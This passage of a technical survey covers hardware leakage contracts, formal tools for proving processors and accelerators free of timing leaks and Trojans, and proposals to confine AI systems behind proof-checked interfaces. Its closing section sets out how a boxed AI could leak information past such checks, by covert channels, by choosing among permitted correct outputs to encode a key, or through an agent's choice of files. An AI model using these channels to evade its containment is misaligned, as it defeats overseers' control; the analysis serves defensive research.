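Processor vendors now publish similar lists. Intel's version is called Data Operand Independent Timing and Arm's is called Data-Independent Timing, and programs have to set a mode bit to turn either one on. Under RISC-V's proposed Zkt extension, the timing of the listed instructions is always independent of their data. The vendors' promises cover the data operands, but on Intel and RISC-V processors, timing may still depend on other things, such as addresses and constants in the code. The promises also don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. According to Reineke, how to express them exactly as leakage contracts is an open research question.

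### Unique Program Execution Checking

A contract is useful only if someone can show that a real design satisfies it. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) introduced Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC), one of the first methods for finding this kind of leak in RTL. UPEC uses self-composition, in which two copies of the processor, differing only in the contents of a protected part of memory, run the same attacker's program. If the program's execution is unique, meaning identical in both copies, the attacker learns nothing about the protected data.

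The property in *VeriCHERI* (2024) allows protected data to enter the processor core, as it does during speculation, but not to influence the architectural state that the attacker's program can see. The two copies of the processor being compared run on the same clock, so a delay also counts as an influence. If a secret slows down one copy, its registers change in a later cycle than the other's.

Model checkers often start from reset, and a processor may need thousands of cycles before its caches and predictors contain anything interesting. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that UPEC instead begins with a symbolic state, which stands for every state that any history of inputs could have produced, so the solver needs to examine only a few cycles. But a symbolic state can also include combinations that the real chip never reaches, and an engineer has to rule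 these out when they cause false alarms.

The 2018 experiments used the Rocket core and a commercial property checker, OneSpin 360 DV-Verify. The researchers checked the original design and vulnerable variants of it, and UPEC detected all the vulnerabilities. One was a timing channel in a processor that executes instructions in order, whereas earlier reports had concerned more complex processors. The check also found that the original design's memory protection unit did not comply with the ISA. The method wasn't fully automatic, because someone had to analyse the alerts about registers that the secret could reach.

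Cryptographic hardware has to process secrets, so a check that bars them from the calculation would reject every useful design. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) adapts UPEC to this case by allowing secrets in the arithmetic and checking whether they affect the control signals that determine timing. The method adjusts the property step by step until it either holds or reveals a data-dependent behaviour, then uses induction to extend the result to runs of any length.

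### Proofs of full contracts

Proving a full contract is harder because the contract relates two descriptions of the same processor, one in instructions and one in clock cycles. Lau and colleagues count four runs in the proof condition, two under the ISA and two on the hardware. Reineke describes a theorem that splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that the processor implements its ISA correctly. For the second, a tool can then take the contract observations directly from the hardware as each instruction completes, so it needs only two copies of the hardware and no model of the ISA.

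A tool called LeaVe uses this approach and has verified contracts for DarkRISCV, Ibex and a version of Sodor, all small open-source cores. Contract Shadow Logic, another such tool, has verified Sodor and a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. Reineke concludes that current techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors.

Lau and colleagues instead prove functional correctness and secrecy together in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written proof. Their processor has four pipeline stages, branch prediction and interrupts. They also wrote a program that checks whether compiled code is constant-time, and proved that program correct. For an existing implementation of the cipher Salsa20, the combined proof covers everything from the compiled code to the values on the processor's wires in each cycle. The proof assumes an abstract model of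 memory, whose response time may depend on addresses but not on data, so someone would still have to verify a real cache against that model.

Independent researchers can't apply any of these methods to most commercial processors because the vendors keep the designs secret. They can instead test finished chips by running pairs of inputs with equal contract traces and looking for differences. Reineke reports that the tool Revizor has found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the same idea to open designs before manufacture.

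### Three tools from 2026

Several recent tools are designed to speed up proofs that compare two copies of a design. They build on IC3, the model-checking algorithm that SecIC3 adapts. IC3 searches for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every clock cycle, and rules out any difference between the copies at the sink. With two copies, the invariant usually has to include many equalities between corresponding registers.

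IC3 builds its invariant by excluding patterns of individual bits, which is an inefficient way to prove that two registers are equal. Tan and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 2n exclusions for n-bit registers, or 128 for 64-bit registers. SecIC3 adds one bit for each pair of registers, which is 1 when their contents differ, so a single exclusion can establish that they are equal. The doubled design is symmetric, so whenever SecIC3 excludes a pattern, it also excludes the same pattern with the two copies swapped.

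Their ten designs include integer and floating-point arithmetic units, a cache, a secure enclave with AES encryption, and the processors Sodor and Rocket. None of them takes constant time for all inputs, so the team restricted each design to inputs for which it does. For the two processors, they excluded branch instructions, which makes the task a version of the safe instruction set problem.

The proof may need an equality between registers that holds only some of the time. For example, while a unit is idle, its register may contain old data that depends on a secret, even though no output uses that data. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, therefore let the solver consider statements such as "these two registers agree whenever the unit is in this control state". Their tool guesses the control states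 from the solver's failed proof attempts. It uses a guess only after the solver has proved it, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't make the proof unsound.

The same group uses a language model to propose larger proof steps. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, distinguish two kinds:

- Functional simplification replaces a complicated block with a short law about its inputs and outputs. The solver has to prove that the real block obeys the law, and then that the secrecy property holds with any block that obeys it.
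- Relational strengthening lists control signals that should be equal in both copies, such as counters. The solver has to prove these equalities together with the secrecy property.

A separate program checks proposals from the language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and rejects any that change the property or add assumptions. The tool also tests the set-up with two deliberate mistakes, a false law about the block and a leak planted by the model. If the solver accepts the false law or misses the leak, the tool rejects the proposal. The model can therefore waste solver time, but its output alone never counts as proof.

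| Tool | Designs | Baseline and time limit | Main result | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecIC3 | 10 | two IC3 tools, ABC-PDR and rIC3; 1 hour | 8 proved, 2.0 to 49.3 times faster | floating-point multiplier and divider |
| Guarded equivalence predicates | 12 | the same two tools, with and without SecIC3's techniques; 30 minutes | 11 proved, including 2 that SecIC3's techniques could not prove in the time | floating-point multiplier |
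| SLED-IFV | 9 | ABC-PDR; 12 hours | 9 proved, including 2 that the baseline could not prove in the time | none of the nine |

SecIC3's largest gain was on the secure enclave, where the proof time fell from 92 seconds to about 2. It couldn't fully prove the floating-point multiplier or the divider secure. For the multiplier, it proved only that no leak occurs in the first 15 cycles, compared with 14 for the best baseline. For the divider, that number rose from 62 to 103. Size alone doesn't explain these failures, because the doubled multiplier has about 18,000 gates, while the doubled Rocket core has about 124,000 and was proved secure in less than two seconds. Dai and colleagues suspect that the multiplier is hard because of its wide arithmetic.

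With guarded predicates, proving the divider took 34 seconds on one of the two underlying tools and 80 on the other. The second newly proved design, `normacc`, is less impressive because the team included it to test equalities that hold only in certain control states. On designs that SecIC3's techniques could already prove, the new method made some proofs up to 10.8 times faster but slowed others. With rIC3, the Rocket proof went from about 5 seconds to at least 123.

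SLED-IFV's largest speedup was 603 times, for a masked adder that took ABC-PDR more than 20 minutes. Masking hides a secret by splitting it into random pieces, and the details of this logic slowed the solver, although the proof needed only the recombined result. The two proofs that had exceeded 12 hours, one for Ibex and one for a small cipher, finished within a minute. These times exclude the language model, which averaged about 25 seconds per attempt. Most designs needed one to four attempts. The team also tested a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose first proposals led to accepted proofs for six of the nine designs. For the other three, it first chose the wrong part of the design, then corrected its choice after the solver rejected it.

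The speedups aren't directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues measured SLED-IFV against unmodified ABC-PDR, not against SecIC3 or their own guarded predicates. Their nine designs also leave out the floating-point multiplier on which the other two tools failed. The Ibex result concerns a fixed constant-time program, so it is much narrower than a contract that covers every program.

None of the three evaluations proves a full leakage contract. Their assumptions are mostly simple restrictions on inputs, whereas a contract assumes that two runs have equal contract traces. Tan and colleagues leave solvers for such assumptions about pairs of runs to future work.

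### Stating the property and proving it

People can now write the secrecy requirement for a processor fairly compactly. Lau and colleagues use a specification of about 700 lines, which covers both how their RISC-V instructions behave and what each one may reveal. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the processor meets the specification. A specification for a commercial processor might not be much longer, but nobody has a method that could prove the processor meets it.

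Getting the contract right still took several attempts. The constant-time rules did not cover speculation, and even an expert team, Lau and colleagues, left out a clause. Their first contract let the hardware expose addresses, branch conditions and zero operands, but they could not complete the proof. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so a program that writes a secret to that register can reveal it through the next jump. The team had to let the hardware expose writes to two such registers as well. Earlier work on constant-time software for RISC-V had missed this because the problem does not appear when reasoning about the software alone.

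The proof exposed that omission because a contract forbids every flow it doesn't list, so the proof fails if the hardware reveals anything unlisted. In OpenTitan, by contrast, no check failed when the engineers forgot an asset. With a contract, the hardware designer doesn't have to list the secrets, and the programmer marks them separately for each program.

If the observer model leaves out something that a real attacker can measure, the proof still succeeds and the leak remains. Someone also has to propose the terms in which a contract describes leakage. Reineke says that LeaSyn, a tool that derives provably correct contracts from a design, relies on human intuition for this step. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) tries to remove that dependence by deriving contracts from tests of finished processors. But tests cover a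 finite number of runs, so they can't show that a contract is complete.

SLED-IFV similarly uses the language model to help find the proof, while the researchers choose the secret, the observation and the assumptions for each design.

### Power, heat and clock frequency

Most current contracts describe an attacker who sees digital values or counts clock cycles. Lau and colleagues consider only timing from one cycle to the next, and exclude power consumption, timing differences within a cycle, and attacks that require physical access. They defend these exclusions as a choice of scope. An attacker may be able to measure a program's running time over a network, whereas measuring power usually requires equipment near the chip.

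A contract can cover power consumption. Reineke defines the attacker as a function from the processor's state to observations, which could include an estimate of power consumption. Researchers have proved such a contract for Ibex, although they had to define by hand how the hardware's states correspond to those in the contract. Such a proof is only as reliable as its estimate of how much power each bit change consumes.

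Clock frequency is harder to exclude on the grounds that an attacker needs physical access. Many processors lower their frequency when they draw too much power or become too hot. Power consumption depends partly on the data being processed, so the frequency can too. Two runs may then take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time, which an attacker can measure remotely. The Hertzbleed attack, published in 2022, used this effect against constant-time cryptographic code. A contract proof that counts cycles remains valid for such a processor but doesn't cover the attack.

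## Detecting hardware Trojans that leak an encryption key

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip design, made by someone who expects engineers to test the chip. The leaks in the previous cases, by contrast, came from oversights or design choices made for speed. A Trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the payload when a rare event occurs, such as a particular input, a sequence of inputs, or a counter reaching a certain value. The payload does the damage, for example by sending out an encryption key. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active.

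### Where a Trojan can enter

Chip companies buy many of their blocks from outside suppliers as intellectual property (IP) cores, then combine them into one design. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2017) treats the chip company and its design software as trusted, and everyone else as a possible attacker.

| Point of entry | Possible attacker | Can a check of the RTL or gates find it? |
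|---|---|---|
| Core bought as RTL code or as gates | the supplier | yes |
| Core bought as a finished physical layout | the supplier | no, unless the buyer first recovers the gates |
| Circuits added for factory testing | an outside contractor | only if the check runs after this step |
| Fabrication | the factory | no, someone has to examine finished chips |

*Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking* (Hu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) also lists a company's own disgruntled employees as a possible source of Trojans.

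The buyer must also be able to read the design. According to *Qihe* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing Verilog code, hardware projects often include cores whose contents are encrypted or otherwise inaccessible. The tool can infer the direction of such a core's ports from the surrounding wires, but that doesn't reveal what the core does.

### Why functional tests rarely reveal one

*VeriChat* (2026) presents an AI assistant for hardware security verification and demonstrates it on a Trojan in part of an AES core. Three particular bytes in a row activate the Trojan, which then leaks the key through a status light over eight clock cycles. The chance of activation is about 6 in 100 million per cycle, so a random test of a million cycles would activate the Trojan only about 6% of the time.

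Even a test that activates the Trojan may not detect it, because the ciphertext can stay correct while the light leaks the key. The functional specification also may not cover every status signal or unused pin. Someone who buys a core usually has no Trojan-free version to compare it with.

Some triggers would take too long for any test to reach. In AES-T1700, a design that Hu, Mao and colleagues examined, the Trojan stays dormant for more than 10³⁸ encryptions, which would take more than 10²¹ years at a billion encryptions per second. No attacker could wait that long either, but the design is useful for testing detection methods.

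### A Trojan in an AES core

AES-T1700 comes from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs into which researchers have inserted Trojans. AES-T400, from the same collection, contains a working AES core and a pin named `Antena` that the core doesn't need. Its trigger is simpler than AES-T1700's. When all 128 bits of a message are 1, the Trojan starts sending the key to that pin as a modulated radio signal.

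In 2018, Hu, Ardeshiricham and colleagues, in *Property Specific Information Flow Analysis for Hardware Security Verification*, checked this design with taint tracking. Their property has two lines:

`set key[0] := high`
`assert Antena == low`

The first line taints the lowest bit of the key and leaves every other input untainted. The second requires the pin to stay untainted. Neither refers to a trigger, a radio signal or a Trojan.

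In simplified form, the Trojan is an AND gate that blocks the key until the trigger becomes 1. The precise and crude taint rules for this gate give different results:

`leak = trigger · key[0]`
`precise: leakᵗ = trigger`
`crude:   leakᵗ = 1`

Under the precise rule, taint reaches the pin only after the solver has found the one message that activates the Trojan. Under the crude rule, taint reaches it even while the Trojan is dormant, so the imprecision that was a nuisance in the earlier cases is useful for a first search.

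The search proceeded as follows:

1. A search of the wiring showed that `key[0]` could reach only two outputs, the ciphertext and `Antena`.
2. With precise rules, the tool could not settle the property for `Antena` within ten minutes.
3. With crude rules, the property failed after 208 seconds, or after 5 seconds once the researchers had removed logic that was irrelevant to it. This could still have been a false positive.
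4. They then used an internal shift register as the sink, with precise rules again. The property failed after 5 seconds on the reduced design, and the tool returned a counterexample in which every bit of the message is 1.

The counterexample contains the trigger, even though nobody had described it to the tool. An engineer can then confirm the leak by encrypting the all-ones message under two keys that differ only in the lowest bit and comparing the contents of the shift register.

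The researchers also used the two kinds of rules to locate the Trojan. They applied precise rules to some of the design's 345 modules and crude rules to the rest, then repeatedly reduced the number of modules with crude rules. The property kept failing quickly even when only the first module had crude rules, and that module contained the Trojan.

### Separating the Trojan's path from the ciphertext's

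As with Intel's security controller, an engineer has to exempt the legitimate flow from the key to the ciphertext. For AES-T400 it was enough to leave the ciphertext out of the list of sinks, because the Trojan uses a different pin. If several signals share an output, the property language of Hu, Ardeshiricham and colleagues can exempt one of them by name:

`assert out == low allow cipher`

Nahiyan and colleagues' method requires less knowledge of the core's internals. Their tool lists every register and output that the key can influence, then removes those that feed the ciphertext. The rest receive information about the key but don't help produce the ciphertext. In AES-T1100, one key bit could influence 42 registers and outputs, and the tool flagged 16 of them as malicious.

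This comparison doesn't work when a Trojan sends the key through the ciphertext port, as in RSA-T100. For such designs, Nahiyan and colleagues compare the lengths of the paths from the key to the output. A path that passes through far fewer gates than the encryption is suspicious, although its length alone doesn't prove anything.

They also argue that the 2016 method cannot distinguish the two paths in RSA-T100, which Hu, Mao and colleagues list among their successes. The 2018 study shows how extra knowledge can distinguish them. An RSA key is always odd, so this core treats its lowest bit as a constant 1, and that bit should never influence the ciphertext. In simulation, taint from the bit reached the ciphertext within 6 seconds because the Trojan had copied it there. A check that exempted all flows to the ciphertext would have missed this flow.

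### Detection results and false alarms

Hu, Mao and colleagues tested seven AES designs and four RSA designs from Trust-Hub and report detecting the Trojan in all eleven. Proofs took 5 to 17 minutes. In four of the AES designs, the key leaks through an XOR gate, which never blocks taint, so the tool found the leak without activating the trigger.

For AES-T1700, researchers found that taint from the key could reach the radio pin, traced it back to a shift register, and then simulated the design with the trigger signal on. The pin sometimes changed value without carrying information about the key, and the taint bit distinguished those changes from the actual leak. An ordinary recording of the pin would not have distinguished them.

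RSA-T400 required a different kind of property because its Trojan replaces the key. The researchers wanted to prove that nothing untrusted can reach the key register, but they didn't know where that register was, so they tainted individual key bits and required the finished ciphertext always to be tainted. The property failed, which showed that the ciphertext no longer depended on the user's key. Unlike the usual alarm, this one can't be a false positive, because it is triggered by a missing taint. The same check revealed an accidental timing leak from the key to the core's ready signal.

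Nahiyan and colleagues adapted software that chip makers already use to find manufacturing faults. It searches for inputs that reveal whether a wire is stuck at 0 or at 1. If it can reveal both faults at some point in the circuit, the wire's value must influence that point. The researchers treated one key bit at a time as the faulty wire and detected the Trojans in all 18 designs they tested, three of which were their own variants. Twelve of the Trojans leaked a key, and six tampered with something important. The software can stop before finishing a difficult search, so a key bit may still influence a point that the software doesn't report.

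In *A Formal Framework for Gate-Level Information Leakage Using Z3*, Zhang, He and colleagues automated the taint check with a general-purpose solver and detected the Trojans they had inserted into 22 circuits. Checking the largest circuit, which had about 100,000 gates, took around five minutes. However, they defined the vulnerable outputs as ones that the Trojan influenced, so the check relied on prior knowledge of where to look.

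These three studies report perfect detection rates, but none reports results for Trojan-free versions of its designs. A tool that flagged every design would have achieved the same rates, so we can infer little about false alarms from them.

Much recent work avoids writing properties by training a program to recognise Trojan gates. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) compares several such detectors on 30 Trust-Hub circuits. A random forest raised the fewest false alarms, at 2.37 per thousand gates, which would mean more than 200 in a core with 100,000 gates. About 58% of the gates it flagged belonged to a Trojan.

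These figures come from randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, which can be misleading because Trust-Hub often uses the same host circuit for several Trojans. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 16 designs based on five hosts. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of Trojan gates found with the share of alarms that were correct.

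| What the detector had not seen in training | Random forest, F1 | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| the individual test gates | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| the test design, though often a variant was in training | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| any design based on the same host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Both detectors lost about half their score on an unfamiliar host, which is what a buyer with a new core has. Xiao and colleagues caution that five hosts are too few for a general estimate, but scores dropped on all five.

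### Which property each Trojan violates

A Trojan can violate confidentiality, integrity or availability (the requirement that the chip keeps working when needed). The table groups the main Trust-Hub payloads by the requirement they violate, and includes another kind of Trojan that no description of the gates can show.

| What the payload does | Example | Property that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
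| sends the key to an unrelated output | AES-T400 | confidentiality, with that output as a sink |
| sends the key out as ciphertext | RSA-T100 | confidentiality, if the exemption for ciphertext is narrow enough |
| copies the key into an internal register to leak it through power consumption | AES-T2000 | confidentiality, if that register is a sink |
| replaces the key, or changes the order in which a program runs | RSA-T400, PIC-T100 | integrity |
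| drains the battery | AES-T1800 | availability, if the property covers unnecessary activity |
| changes the transistors but not the logical design | none, since Trust-Hub's gate-level designs cannot show it | none at the level of gates |

Ordinary assertions can express some availability requirements, such as the rule that every request is eventually granted. A chip with a Trojan that drains the battery can still grant every request on time, so that rule wouldn't detect the Trojan. Hu, Mao and colleagues exclude such Trojans.

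AES-T2000 and the last row both involve physical effects, but only AES-T2000 changes the logic. Its payload has to move the key into a register before power consumption can reveal it, and a tool can track that movement. Researchers have also studied Trojans below the level of gates, including changes to the impurities that control how a transistor behaves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) traces this work back to at least 2013. After such a change, the gates on the chip differ from the ones the engineer checked, so a valid proof about the checked gates doesn't apply to the chip.

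Engineers can look for such changes by measuring finished chips. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes how to search for Trojans by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions, without comparing them to those of a trusted chip. The evaluation used an AES core with four Trojans derived from two Trust-Hub designs. As the title indicates, the method is for Trojans that have been activated, so it could miss a dormant one.

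### Proof-carrying hardware

A buyer could also ask the supplier to prove that a core is free of Trojans. In proof-carrying hardware, the supplier delivers the design with a formal proof of a stated theorem, and the buyer runs a program that checks each step. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when Stephanie Drzevitzky published a paper, cited in *SynFuzz* (2025), on chips that change their circuits during operation. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier, because an invalid proof fails the check.

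The buyer has to choose the theorem, because a dishonest supplier would choose one that the Trojan satisfies. For example, the Trojan in AES-T400 never changes the ciphertext, so a supplier could prove that the design always returns the correct ciphertext. To exclude the Trojan, the buyer would have to ask for a theorem that restricts where the key may go.

The buyer still has to choose the source, sinks and exemptions that a taint property requires. Hu, Mao and colleagues point out that one such method requires designers to reason carefully about where information may be declassified, which is difficult for hardware designers without security expertise. Nahiyan and colleagues criticise a related scheme that gives each signal a sensitivity rating and lowers it after certain operations. If those operations also occur on a Trojan's path, the scheme can treat leaked information as harmless.

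Proof-carrying hardware therefore shifts the work of proving to the supplier, but not the work of specifying. Proving can take considerable work. Someone usually has to translate the design into a formal language, and Zhang and colleagues note that people must construct proofs by hand when using interactive theorem provers. The buyer must also confirm that the translated design matches the one the supplier delivered.

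### Can these checks find an unknown Trojan?

Researchers often say information-flow verification can find Trojans that nobody has described in advance. The AES-T400 result supports this, since the property specified only a key bit and a pin, and the tool found the trigger by itself. The same property would apply to a Trojan with a different trigger if it used the same pin.

AES-T2000 shows the limit of the claim. Nahiyan and colleagues used JasperGold SPV to check whether a key bit could reach any of this core's outputs, and the tool found no leak. The Trojan stores the key in an internal register, and a buyer who doesn't know how the core works has no reason to list that register as a sink. The tool could have checked whether the key reached the register, but nobody had written that property. OpenTitan's engineers face the same problem of incomplete property lists.

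For one class of hardware, a single property can replace most of the list. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines accelerators in which each result depends only on the current input. An AES core that encrypts each block separately is an example. Most Trojan triggers break this rule because they have to store something, such as earlier messages or a count of encryptions.

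The method compares two copies of the accelerator that receive the same inputs from now on but may have had different histories:

`assume: both copies receive the same inputs`
`prove:  every register and output that the inputs reach is equal in both copies`

This is noninterference with the accelerator's past as the source and nearly everything inside the accelerator as a sink. The solver can start the copies in any two states, including one where the Trojan is about to act and one where it is dormant. A Trojan triggered after 10³⁸ encryptions is therefore no harder to detect than one triggered after four. The researchers split the property into steps of one clock cycle each and use a separate search to list any registers that the inputs never reach.

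The method detected every Trojan in the 28 Trust-Hub accelerators tested. The payloads included radio signals, extra power consumption, battery drain and altered ciphertext. In AES-T1400, for example, the Trojan leaks key bits by shifting them into a register that increases power consumption. The property failed because the register held different values in the two copies, so the solver didn't need a model of power. Each proof took one to three seconds.

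Duque Antón and colleagues also checked Trojan-free designs. The AES versions produced no false alarms, and the RSA versions produced two, which an engineer could explain and exclude. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier perfect scores because the tool also accepted clean designs and nobody specified where the leak was.

The guarantee covers any payload that affects the logic, but it doesn't cover every trigger. A Trojan whose trigger and payload depend only on the current input can behave identically in both copies. The researchers excluded three designs with simple triggers of this kind, for which other methods exist. A Trojan-free accelerator that chains its blocks, so that each ciphertext depends on the previous one, would fail the check unless an engineer added assumptions about the stored value. In an additional test on a serial interface, which has more complex control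 logic, the method found the Trojan but also raised three false alarms. The researchers leave processors, whose behavior depends on their past by design, to future work.

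## An AI whose only output is a program with a proof

A buyer of proof-carrying hardware doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a checker rejects any design without a valid proof. Some researchers want to treat AI systems in the same way. They expect future systems to be more capable than their users, and they doubt that anyone will be able to verify what such a system is trying to do. They therefore propose to restrict its output:

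1. A person writes a formal specification of a program.
2. The AI, which has no other connection to the outside, returns a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A checker examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the program leaves the box. If not, nothing leaves.

This arrangement is a specification interface. The checker is often Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Subramanian (2026) writes in *Lean* that it uses a small trusted kernel to check proofs from untrusted sources. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency describes how it funds related tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artefacts.

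### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service may return wrong results, which give the customer evidence of a fault, or it may leak the data to the service's owner, which usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller.

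Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Each has a counterpart in a boxed AI.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for a boxed AI |
|---|---|---|
| storage | a file that the service's owner reads later | any file or memory that outlasts the session |
| legitimate | the bill for the service, which its owner must receive | the program that the AI returns |
| covert | the load that the service puts on the computer | the time that the AI takes to answer |

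A confined program must not keep any memory between calls. Forbidding it to call other programs would then be enough, but Lampson considered that impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. He allowed calls to trusted programs and added a rule called masking, which requires the caller to determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the caller computes the bill from the vendor's published prices, and the program can only accept or reject the job. Without masking, even a bill in a restricted format could carry "a few bits or tens of bits". The operating system has to enforce the caller's choice for covert channels, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk accesses. If the caller can accept some leakage, limiting how much a covert channel can carry takes fewer resources. Lampson doubted that anyone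 could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied the confinement problem to AI. The aim is to keep an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a confinement authority permits it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to gain time.

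In Lampson's problem, the service's answer was no threat because it went to the customer who owned the data. A boxed AI's answer goes to the people the box is meant to protect. They may be people who must not learn a secret, or people the AI is trying to influence.

### A prototype in a toy language

Forall LLC, a small contractor that brings formal methods to AI security, has published a prototype of a specification interface called formal confinement. The user states what must be true before the program runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). Together with the program, these form a Hoare triple. For a program that swaps two variables, the triple is:

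`{x = a and y = b}   t := x; x := y; y := t   {x = b and y = a}`

The AI has to supply the program in the middle of the triple and a Lean proof that the triple holds. Programs are written in Imp, a teaching language with variables, conditionals and loops but no files, clock or network, so they have almost no way to break Lampson's rules.

The developers found that a proof took 1.5 to 4.2 times as many tokens (the units in which language models process text) as the program, a ratio called the verification burden. If an AI uses 10,000 tokens to write a program, the proof would take another 15,000 to 42,000. According to an attendee's notes on a session about the work, *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), it did not yet run well on the frontier models of the time. The ratios come from toy programs and from models more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would need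 for real software.

The developers distinguish two ways software can fail. A program may not match its specification, or the specification may not match what people need. A proof rules out only the first. They therefore limit their proposal to programs that people can specify precisely, above all pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else. They don't suggest writing human values into a specification, because a capable optimiser would exploit any error in it. They also don't suggest proving that the AI itself is correct, because proofs about neural networks have taken a lot of resources even for toy networks on toy problems.

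They also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably escape through a side channel. They are betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, and that a verified box will be a useful layer of defence in the meantime. The prototype offers no evidence about that timing, but it does show that the protocol can run from start to finish without anyone having to trust the model's weights.

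*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to answers. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can check, and an answer y to a question x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The working examples include a tax calculation and a check on an autonomous vehicle. The framework does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule.

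### Checking every action an AI could take

Many AI systems act through an agentic framework, ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that such a framework enforces a safety policy whatever the AI does. They represent the AI as a procedure without a body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier then has to assume that the procedure could return any value of its declared type, which is known as havoc semantics. The type lists the actions that the framework accepts, so a proof covers every sequence of those actions, regardless of how the AI was trained or how capable it is.

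The policy is a condition on a single step:

`policy(state before, action, event, state after)`

The event is what the framework does to the outside world in response to the action. If the framework rejects the action, the event is that nothing happens. The theorem relates a detailed model of the framework to a simpler, abstract one, and it needs three facts:

1. The abstract model obeys the policy at every step, whatever actions it receives.
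2. For every step of the detailed model, the abstract model has a matching step with the same action and a corresponding event.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step that it matches.

For any AI whose actions are fed to both models, the second fact lets the abstract model follow the detailed one step by step. The abstract model never breaks the policy, so by the third fact the detailed one never does either.

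Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The result covers the real world only if every effect the AI can have outside passes through the checked interface, an assumption they call effect exclusivity. A direct network connection or a flaw in the operating system would let the AI bypass that interface. The proof also guarantees less when the interface is broader, and very little if one of the permitted actions is to run any command.

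Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which brought back a problem seen in OpenTitan. To stop the model from restating what the code does, the researchers hid the code from it while it derived the safety property. The property template had no field for one of the program's sensitive effects, and in a comparison run where the model could see the code, it left the nearest equivalent field empty. A requirement about an empty field is always true, so the proof succeeded even though nothing monitored the effect. The specification also passed all three automatic quality checks, including one meant to catch empty requirements.

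Moon and Varshney exclude what they call content-level properties, such as truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. They also leave timing and side channels out of the model.

The policy checks one step of one run, so it is an ordinary assertion and can't express a secrecy hyperproperty such as noninterference. Suppose an agent may read any of 1,024 files in its workspace, and someone outside can see which file it reads. Every choice obeys the policy, but each read can convey ten bits of what the agent knows.

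### Counting the bits in a correct answer

A specification interface has the same weakness. Suppose that a person asks for a schedule of ten tasks, and the specification requires only that each task appear exactly once. The tasks can go in any order, so the specification permits

`10! = 3,628,800 schedules,   log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits`

An AI can send a message by numbering the schedules from 0 to 3,628,799 and returning the one whose number is the message. A reader who knows the numbering can recover the message. The proof is always valid because every schedule is correct. Six such answers can carry a 128-bit key.

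An AI that may choose among N permitted outputs can convey at most log₂ N bits in one answer. Clarkson and colleagues' test for bounded leakage gives the same figure. The limit depends only on the specification, so it holds even for an AI that nobody has examined. A functional specification therefore limits leakage, although that is not its purpose, and the limit is useful only if N is small.

For programs, N is usually enormous. A specification that fixes the result for every input still leaves open how the program computes it. Ten variables can be given the names a to j in 10! ways, which gives another 21.8 bits. Comments, redundant instructions and the choice of algorithm add more, and often the only limit is the length of the file. The proof is at least as flexible. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, an essay from 2010, points out that a valid proof of a famous theorem could contain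 an encoded threat. The checker should therefore discard the proof after checking it.

A Hoare triple also doesn't restrict what the program does when its precondition is false. If the precondition says that a list isn't empty, a program that prints a stored secret whenever it receives an empty list still meets the specification, and its proof is valid. The empty list works like the trigger of a hardware Trojan.

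### How refinement can destroy noninterference

Computer scientists met this problem decades ago in the theory of refinement, the method of developing a program by making a specification more and more concrete. In the usual definition, an implementation refines a specification if everything the implementation can do is something the specification permits. In terms of traces:

`traces(implementation) ⊆ traces(specification)`

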